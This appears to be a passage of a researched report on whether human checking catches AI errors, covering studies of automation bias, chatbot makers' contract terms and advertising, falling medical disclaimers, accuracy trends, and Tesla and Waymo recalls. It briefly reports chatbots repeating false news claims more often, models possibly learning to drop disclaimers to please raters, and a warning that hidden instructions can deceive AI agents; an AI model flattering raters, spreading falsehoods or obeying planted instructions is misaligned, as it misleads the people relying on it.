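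When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, beating the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with Cabrera, Perer and Hong's experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

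If so, a general duty to check is most useful with a mediocre product and may do harm with an excellent one. AI models have improved much since 2023, so users now perform worse than the AI on more tasks. As a firm improves its chatbot, its "check the answer" notice therefore becomes less useful, unless the notice specifies which answers need checking.

In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians gained little from access to a language model that outscored them. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

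Part of that loss came from the way physicians used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 clinicians the same cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own assessment, compare it with the clinician's, list the disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% with usual resources and between 82% and 85% with the model. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the instructions, because the underlying model alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. A firm can make this kind of improvement without training a better model.

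Members of the public can make even less use of a model's ability. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. The models alone chose the right next step, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time. Their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

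Automation bias explains little of this. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and telling those users to check the answer would not have supplied the missing symptoms. Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. On average, the models offered 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

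The three models are old, and a newer one that asked better questions might lose less accuracy with real users. But neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do, so a firm can't use those tests to establish how reliable its product is in practice. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real people before release.

### Ways to make checking work better

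One popular remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI assessed two cases correctly and the third incorrectly.

In that third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing the AI's wrong assessment. The people who judged first then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of their final decisions were right, which is not clearly better than the 34.2% for people who saw the AI first. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again improved initial judgements but did not detectably protect the final decision.

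In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong assessment, but another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. Counting only the people who accepted the AI's assessment would miss most of the damage.

Committing to an answer first can also lead people to keep a wrong answer when the AI offers a better one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored about the same overall as those who saw the AI's output first, but 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out people who had not followed the instructions.

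The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model anchored on the clinician's diagnoses. A firm that offers AI as a second opinion could avoid this by hiding the user's answer from the model until it has given its own.

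Of the clinicians who went first, 95% said they would use the tool in their daily work, so the extra step did not put them off. Other users may be less patient. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on choosing healthier meals, people who decided first did better when the AI was wrong, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. A firm competing for subscribers would be reluctant to adopt those designs.

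Telling users the error rate costs much less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify images of invented tissue samples by their main colour. An AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 images, always on the same kind of image. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. Those who read the 20% figure followed less of the wrong advice than those who read neither, though the difference was clear only in the second half of the assisted task.

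Afterwards, the students guessed how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing guessed 22.3% on average, the closest to the true rate of 16.7%, yet they had made the most errors on the images the AI got wrong. This is a small example of why trust calibration is a weak target, since these students had a fairly accurate idea of the AI's overall reliability and still followed it when it was wrong.

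There is less evidence for teaching people about AI in general. The Pakistani physicians still followed bad advice after a 20-hour course, although the course may have helped a little, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Practice with feedback looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case. When people got this feedback along with explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations.

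None of those papers randomly assigned the feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. If the pattern holds, it favours products whose errors users soon discover. A programmer discovers an error when code fails to run, but someone given a false account of tenancy law may never discover it, and so may not learn when to doubt the chatbot.

### Who takes the blame

When a check fails, the person who was supposed to do it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human with limited control takes the blame and protects the technology and its maker. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France 447, whose autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Elish argues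 that accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had put them in that position.

Agudo and colleagues similarly observe that people credit a government algorithm when it is right and blame its overseer when it is wrong. Elish's case studies show how this happens but don't measure how often. Sometimes the overseer deserves the blame, since a lawyer, for example, can look up a citation in minutes. The argument against blaming the overseer is much stronger for the 44 decisions in which CORA and the physician were both wrong, because the physician lacked the knowledge needed for the check.

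In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the human in charge, and nobody has to show that the system is good enough to use.

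*Putting a human in the loop* (2024) found that adding a human monitor made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate. The monitors were also poor at catching the worst errors. They adjusted 60% of the recommendations with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the others, and made smaller corrections to the worst ones.

Overseers outside the laboratory may intervene even less. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that Catalan officials depart from the ratings of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, in only 3.2% of cases. Fewer than two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. But the 3.2% covers all of the system's ratings, and many of those may be right.

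Human oversight of AI has worked in some studies. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses but usually caught them. Cardiologists with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations by pathologists, and only 12 observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

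These overseers were specialists who could examine the evidence themselves. Together with the other experiments, the trials suggest that oversight works best when the person is good at the task without the AI, can see the evidence behind its answer, and later finds out who was right. Agudo and colleagues add that overseers need enough time, and the authority and incentive to disagree. Green's proposal fits these findings because it would let an agency rely on human oversight once it had evidence that the oversight worked. A chatbot maker that tells the public to check important information provides almost none of these conditions, and nobody requires it to show that the checking works.

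### How many errors a duty to check would catch

Four of the experiments show how often people were right on the items where the AI was wrong.

| Who did the checking | Right without AI | Right after wrong AI advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | not measured | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Physicians (Chanda and colleagues) | 52% | 34% |
| Public, judging first (Agudo and colleagues) | 66% | 43% |
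| Students in the third experiment (Vicente and Matute) | 96% | 65% to 68% |

The last row comes from a task so easy that people working alone hardly ever failed. On harder tasks, people caught between a fifth and a half of the AI's errors, and a third is a reasonable estimate. In every experiment that also tested people without the AI, those using it did worse on the items it got wrong.

If users of the chatbot that gets 40 answers in 1,000 wrong examined every answer and caught a third of the errors, they would still accept about 27 wrong answers. The repaired version gives them 10 wrong answers without any checking. Most users don't examine every answer. If the roughly 30% who told F-Secure that they regularly check answers caught a third of the errors they received, and everyone else caught none, users would catch about 4 of the 40.

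The people in these four experiments had little or no access to other sources. More access should raise the figure, though perhaps not by much. In the experiment on hedged medical answers, people could look things up, but they still chose correctly less than half the time when the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging.

The biggest unknown is how often people catch AI errors when errors are rare. The AI in these four experiments was wrong on 12% to 33% of items, so people had plenty of chances to become suspicious. Someone whose chatbot has been right for weeks has less reason to look closely at the next answer. The lung pathology trial had a realistically low error rate of about 2%, but its 12 cases of harm can't be used to calculate the share of errors caught, because the pathologists may have independently made some of the AI's other 108 errors. That share is also unknown for people at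 home who ask about a drug dose with no researcher asking them to judge the answer.

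## What chatbot makers say in terms, advertising and answers

Microsoft (2025) wrote in the consumer terms for its AI assistant, Copilot, that the product was "for entertainment purposes only". It told users not to rely on Copilot for important advice and to use it at their own risk. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Microsoft was meanwhile promising on its product pages to "transform the way you work".

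That combination suits a firm, which gains most when users trust its product but the law doesn't entitle them to.

### What Copilot's users agreed to

Microsoft's Copilot terms took effect on October 24, 2025, and people accepted them by using Copilot. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot could give convincing answers that were wrong, told users to check information before acting on it, and gave no warranty. If Copilot carried out a task for a user, the user was "solely responsible" for the results. Users also agreed to cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees if their use of Copilot led to a claim.

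Much of this would be unnecessary for a product that people used only for fun. The same document had rules for shopping through Copilot and for letting it act on the user's behalf.

The terms covered the Copilot apps and websites for individuals, and conversations with Copilot inside other apps. They did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells to businesses, unless that product's own terms said so. Office Watch made this distinction in *Microsoft Calls Copilot "Entertainment Only" While Selling It as a Productivity Tool*, and blamed Microsoft for the confusion. A fair comparison therefore needs advertising for the consumer version. In a note on that version, Microsoft (2026) introduced Copilot as a way to get "from idea to finished work" and said it could "deliver completed to-dos". By November 2026, Microsoft was describing it on its home page as "AI built to help you get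 things done".

Those descriptions are newer than the terms, and Microsoft had by then promised to drop the entertainment clause, after social media users noticed and mocked it in April 2026. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, Microsoft called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and said it would change it in the next update.

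That explanation is only partly convincing. Similar wording does go back to 2023, when the terms described the services as "for entertainment purposes" and not error-free. But in October 2025, about six months before disowning the wording, Microsoft had "rewritten and reorganized" the terms and changed the phrase to "for entertainment purposes only".

The clause and its predecessors attracted little notice for almost three years, which suggests that they did little to lower users' trust, although nobody seems to have measured the effect. When the warning reached a large audience, Microsoft said it was out of date. If Microsoft had wanted customers to expect less from Copilot, it could have used the publicity to repeat the warning. It may also have believed that the clause undersold its product.

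### The $10 limit

Removing the word "entertainment" does not by itself give users more protection. Copilot's consumer users also accept the Microsoft Services Agreement, the company's general contract for consumer products. According to Microsoft's *Updates* page, a new version of the agreement took effect on September 30, 2026, with a renamed Copilot section and a clearer list of the versions of Copilot it covers. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online contracts, quotes the agreement as limiting damages to one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. The agreement also bans class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together.

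The limit could determine whether the firm repairs the invented chatbot from the section on economic models, which does $50 of harm with each wrong answer a user relies on. Suppose the firm is strictly liable, every harmed user makes a claim, and courts enforce a limit of $10 per claim. The repair costs 60 cents per use but saves the firm only 27 cents in damages and earns it about 5 cents in extra revenue, so the firm leaves the errors in place. Without the limit, the repair would save $1.35 in damages, and the firm would make it. Courts do not always uphold such limits, but few people would go through an individual arbitration to find out whether they could recover more than $10.

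The agreement also forbids people to use Microsoft's AI services for decisions with serious consequences for anyone's finances, job or legal position "without appropriate human oversight". This makes the customer responsible for oversight, but Microsoft doesn't have to show that the customer can do it. Ben Green raised the same objection to government policies that require human oversight without showing that people can provide it.

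### Performance as users expect it

In its 2026 note, Microsoft says that developers often define performance by accuracy, but that it broadly takes performance to mean that Copilot "performs as users expect". Its reason is that two people can look at the same output and disagree about how useful it is.

This definition is sensible for a poem or a draft email, but for a factual question it would let a firm improve performance by persuading people to expect mistakes. Microsoft doesn't appear to use it that way. The note describes several measures that act on the answers themselves, such as basing them on web search results and testing for content that the sources don't support. Microsoft also updates its tests each time the product changes.

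Some warnings in the note are more useful than anything in the entertainment clause because they identify particular risks that users can act on. Microsoft tells users, for example, that Copilot worked best in English at its release and that malicious hidden instructions can deceive AI agents.

But some of the features Microsoft promotes make checking harder. It encourages people to double-check facts, while also inviting them to get quick answers by voice, "completely hands-free". In voice mode, the links to sources appear in the written transcript, so someone who asks a question while cooking would have to stop, find the transcript and open the links. Most participants in the experiment on links never clicked one, even when it was in front of them.

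### The other firms

Microsoft's competitors warn about errors too, but in milder terms. According to ITPro, xAI asks users not to treat output as "the sole source of truth or factual information, or as professional advice", and OpenAI uses the same language. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate" and that its actions may contain errors. Google's 2023 terms for generative AI told users not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

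Chatbot makers are more confident in their advertising than in their terms. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. The following month, Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5, calling it the best coding model in the world. In 2024, Google promoted AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, by promising that "Google will do the Googling for you".

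None of these pairs is a direct contradiction. Experts make mistakes, and the best coding model in the world can still write faulty code. Telling people not to use a chatbot as their only source still lets them use it as one of several. Copilot's clause was different because it disclaimed the practical uses that Microsoft was promoting. Among the others, Google's pair comes closest to a contradiction, because people who let Google do the searching have less reason to open the pages that would reveal an error.

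Like Microsoft, the four competitors put one message in their advertising and the other in their terms. People see the advertising before they choose a product, but many never open the terms.

### Disclaimers in the answers

Users are much more likely to see a warning in the answer itself, but these warnings have become less common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models from 2022 to 2025 included a medical disclaimer in their responses to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The images were mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions.

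| Task | Earliest models | 2025 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

About 5 in 500 answers from the 2025 models had a disclaimer, compared with about 130 in 500 in 2022. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to be a "non-optional safety feature" of all medical output, adapted to how serious the case is. The experiments on warnings give little support for putting the same sentence under every answer, but more for adapting it to the case.

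A 2026 study from JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, seems to show the opposite. About 97% of the 908 responses it examined advised the user to see a professional.

The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted a disclaimer only if the answer acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. "See a doctor if the pain lasts more than two days" does not meet that definition, but it counts as advice to see a professional. A chatbot can give such advice in every answer without expressing doubt about its diagnosis.

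Advice to see a doctor may help people more than a disclaimer would, because it tells them what to do. But if 97% of answers include it, the advice alone can't help people distinguish a brain haemorrhage from a tension headache. They need to know whether to go now or next week, and a count of referrals doesn't measure whether the chatbot tells them that.

A firm can keep a disclaimer but make it hard to find, as Google did with its AI Overviews. *The Guardian* reported in February 2026 that Google's health disclaimer appeared only after a user clicked "Show more", and then at the bottom in smaller, lighter type. Google replied that the summaries themselves often advise people to seek medical attention, which doesn't address the complaint that people weren't told the summary might be wrong.

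The fall in disclaimers has several possible causes. Firms may have removed them because customers find them annoying, which fits Bo and colleagues' experiment, where people rated advice lower when it came with a disclaimer. Models may also have learned to omit them without anyone deciding that they should, if the people who rated answers during training preferred the ones without. Developers may have concluded that the models had become good enough to do without disclaimers, or that the disclaimers didn't work. Firms may also have started to rely on the standing notice at the edge of the screen, which isn't included in a count of disclaimers in the output.

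### Have the products become more accurate?

If chatbots became more accurate as their warnings disappeared, users' higher trust could be justified. Greater accuracy would also support the argument that competition already makes firms improve their products, regardless of their contract terms.

The clearest improvement appears in tests of Google's AI Overviews that the startup Oumi ran for *The New York Times*, using the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Google objected that the questions don't resemble what people search for.

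Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported each answer. Over the same period, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. A user who followed the standard advice and clicked the links would therefore more often have failed to confirm a correct answer.

Public broadcasters found improvement from a worse starting point. When BBC journalists rated AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, the share with at least one significant problem fell from 51% in late 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. In a wider European Broadcasting Union study of 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, the share was 45%. These figures include poor sourcing and opinion presented as fact, so they are not error rates. Only 20% of answers in the wider study had major accuracy problems. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, which gives them some reason to be strict.

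NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that chatbots did worse than before on its tests, which use false claims circulating in the news. NewsGuard designs some of the prompts to get the chatbot to repeat those claims.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

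The chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Of the 31 percentage points that had been non-answers, 14 became corrections and 17 became repeated falsehoods. Even among the questions they answered, the share of falsehoods rose from 26% to 35%. Anthropic made the same tradeoff on a smaller scale between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This tradeoff leaves users who can't recognize a false news story worse off.

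All of these products have changed since, and the models behind them are better. But the fall in wrong answers on AA-Omniscience can't be compared directly with these figures, because that test measures what a model knows without help, while these products can search the web.

The improvements are large enough to take the argument from competition seriously. Firms reduced errors while their contracts still denied responsibility for them, so fear of paying damages can't be their only reason for doing so. Microsoft evidently thinks accuracy sells to businesses. In its November 2026 announcement *Copilot that understands your organization*, it promised "more accurate and useful answers" from a version that draws on an organisation's own data.

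But progress has been uneven, as the economic models would predict. In Spence's model, a firm without liability gains from an improvement only to the extent that buyers notice it. Accuracy rose fastest on short factual answers, where reviewers and benchmarks make it easy to see. Google's answers more often linked to pages that only partly supported them, which very few customers would notice. The decline in non-answers also fits the model, because customers always notice when a chatbot doesn't answer but often don't notice when it is wrong.

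### Which kind of trust firms are lowering

Firms seem to treat the two kinds of trust differently rather than trying to lower users' expectations in general. In contracts, they tell users not to rely on their products. In advertising and answers, where users form their beliefs, the products look more capable and medical disclaimers have nearly disappeared. Microsoft had a commercial reason to build confidence in Copilot, because fewer than one in 30 eligible users was paying for it, according to an April 2026 report in The Next Web.

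However, chatbot screens still carry notices, Microsoft publishes some specific warnings, and most health answers send people to a professional. None of these studies measured users' trust, so users may trust chatbots no more than they did in 2022. A person who has caught a chatbot in several mistakes may not trust it more because of advertising or missing disclaimers.

Outsiders cannot tell from the published record whether any firm planned the split between its contracts and its advertisements. Lawyers write contracts to limit the worst possible loss, and marketing departments write advertisements to win customers, so the two could produce this split without discussing it. The history of the entertainment clause fits either a deliberate strategy or a lawyer's routine edit to an old sentence that nobody in marketing had read.

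Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the firms. If a chatbot maker found in its own tests that a warning prevented harm but reduced subscriptions, and then removed the warning, its motive would be fairly clear. Internal documents could also show whether it had estimated the cost of a fix and decided that adding a sentence to its terms was cheaper.

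## Driver assistance: renaming, reminders and repairs

Carmakers in the United States often have to hand over the kind of internal records that chatbot makers can mostly keep private. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can demand a company's crash data, videos and engineering analyses, and fine it for refusing. Its investigations and a California case about advertising show in some detail what happened when firms lowered drivers' expectations and when they changed their cars.

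A driver-supervised system can steer, accelerate and brake, but a person has to watch the road the whole time and take over when it fails. A self-driving system does all the driving, so nobody inside has to supervise it.

### Drivers who passed the attention checks

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-supervised system that uses cruise control to keep a distance from the car ahead and Autosteer to keep the car in its lane. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the notice that closed a long investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

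NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or brake for. Another 145 cars left slippery roads, and 111 crashed after the driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so a driver could comply with the reminders without watching the road.

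Drivers without Autopilot also crash because they aren't looking, and the analysis has no comparable timings for them. The figures therefore show that the reminders failed in these crashes, but not how much Autopilot contributed to the inattention. The laboratory experiments on automation bias make it plausible that Autopilot contributed.

NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded when a driver tried to adjust the steering. It resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas competitors' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. This could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA thought the name added to this problem, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver isn't in control, while other carmakers use words like "assist".

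### A new name

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, challenged the names of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", a more ambitious system that also needs supervision. The site described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves and the names were misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as finding that Tesla's naming belonged to a "long but unlawful tradition" of misleading buyers through deliberate ambiguity.

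The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but chose not to suspend the manufacturing licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the DMV dropped the suspension, announcing in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

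The DMV ruled that Tesla's advertising was misleading, but it didn't require safer cars. A firm can fix misleading advertising by describing the same product accurately. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* reports that Tesla also removed Autosteer from the features included with new cars, apparently in part because of the ruling.

Buyers see a new name before they pay, which gives it an advantage over a disclaimer in a contract. It could lower the trust people actually have in the system, as well as the trust they are legally entitled to place in it. But the remaining name contains the words "Full Self-Driving", and many owners learned to use their cars under the old names. The DMV's announcements include no evidence that drivers are now more attentive.

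### Stronger reminders

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars (recall 23V838) because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla wrote in its filing that it did so "while not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis, as quoted in webBikeWorld's *Tesla Troubles NHTSA Finds Defective Autosteer in Over 2 Million Models*. It sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update.

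The update was meant to make warnings more effective and to make it clearer whether Autosteer was on. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened* quotes a further measure, "eventual suspension from Autosteer use" for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. This is stronger than a chatbot's notice, because a driver who keeps ignoring the warnings loses the feature. But none of these changes helped the car recognise a truck crossing its path.

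NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and, the same day, opened a new one, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update, none with a recorded injury, and worrying results from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left some apparently related software changes out of the recall.

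The 20 crashes don't prove that the reminders failed. NHTSA's earlier analysis found 216 crashes of the same three kinds in about a year of reports ending in August 2023, or around 18 a month. The 20 later crashes came from four and a half months, or fewer than 5 a month. This large apparent improvement is uncertain because the earlier number came from a finished review, the later one came from an early count, and neither accounts for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

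NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 98.8% of the cars as remedied by the end of 2025. That figure counts cars that no longer need the update, so it would be just as high if the update had no effect on drivers.

A warning that appears when the cameras can't see would be more useful than a constant reminder, but the car has to detect that its cameras are failing. In March 2026, NHTSA moved an inquiry into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility to a more advanced stage. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system missed the poor visibility or alerted the driver too late. The system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same weakness in perception could cause both the crash and the missing warning. A chatbot has a similar problem when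 its internal confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Repairs to a slow-moving car

Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" lets owners move a parked car a short distance with a phone app while they watch it. In January 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 2.6 million cars. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, mostly into parked cars, garage doors and gates, and nobody was hurt. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), Tesla's updates made the cars better at detecting obstacles, noticing blocked cameras and responding to moving gates.

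NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2026, partly because of the repairs. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla ‘Actually Smart Summon’ feature* reports that the regulator also cited how rare and minor the crashes were, and that closing an inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists. Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, mentions six updates and millions of sessions in its post *NHTSA Closes Tesla Smart Summon Investigation* (2026). If "millions" means at least two million, no more than one session in 20,000 ended in a reported crash.

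Tesla responded to the complaints about Smart Summon by changing the software. Because owners are supposed to supervise the feature, it could have just told them more sternly to watch the car. One likely reason it didn't is that owners notice these errors at once. An owner whose car hits the garage door complains, and also notices when a later version stops in time. In Spence's model, that gives a firm a reason to improve its product even without liability.

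### No driver to warn

Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have no driver to remind, and a warning in the company's app can't protect a child getting off a school bus. In autumn 2025, the robotaxis began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to a feature meant to stop its cars from blocking buses. After a software release in August 2025, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo recorded its first known case on September 22, identified the fault in October, and updated all 3,067 affected systems between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo owned every car, so it didn't have to notify any owners.

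Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But schools in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January 2026, with the latest on January 12.

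In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

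The repair didn't end the violations, but it may have made them much rarer. Cars had driven with the fault for only about two months before the update, and the period after it was much longer. If there were 10 violations in the two months before and 15 in the ten months after, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have dropped from 5 to 1.5. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure. NHTSA can calculate it if Waymo answered the agency's December 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, which asked how many times each car had encountered one.

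A firm with no driver to warn can also stop operating where its product is unreliable. After problems around construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. According to the company's account, published by NHTSA (2026), the new software began to reach cars on June 16 and freeway trips began to resume on June 25. Restricting service is like a chatbot declining to answer, and it gives the firm a strong reason to finish the repair, since it earns nothing from trips it doesn't make. The Austin school district likewise asked Waymo to stay off the roads around the start and end of the school day.

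Repairs can also leave problems unsolved. On November 30, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The closed-lane failure seems similar to the problem from June, although the cause may be different.

### Benavides v. Tesla

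In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was badly injured.

In 2025, the jury considered two product claims against Tesla: that Autopilot's design was defective, partly because Tesla let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about Autopilot's limits. A better warning might have answered the second claim, but answering the first would have required a different design. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, but that figure doesn't show how much weight jurors gave to each claim.

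Insurance Journal reports that Tesla has to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. If the $42.6 million is Tesla's 33% share, the jury put the victims' total losses at about $129 million.

A firm that expects to pay for only a third of the harm it causes has too little reason to make repairs. If the chatbot maker in the economic example paid 33% of its users' losses, a 60-cent repair would save it about 45 cents in damages and bring in about 5 cents in extra revenue, so it would leave the errors in place. Because of punitive damages, Tesla instead owes nearly twice the victims' losses, but a firm can't predict whether the next jury will award punitive damages.

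Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee deserved all the blame, that the car wasn't defective, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also denied having shown the reckless disregard for life that Florida requires for punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

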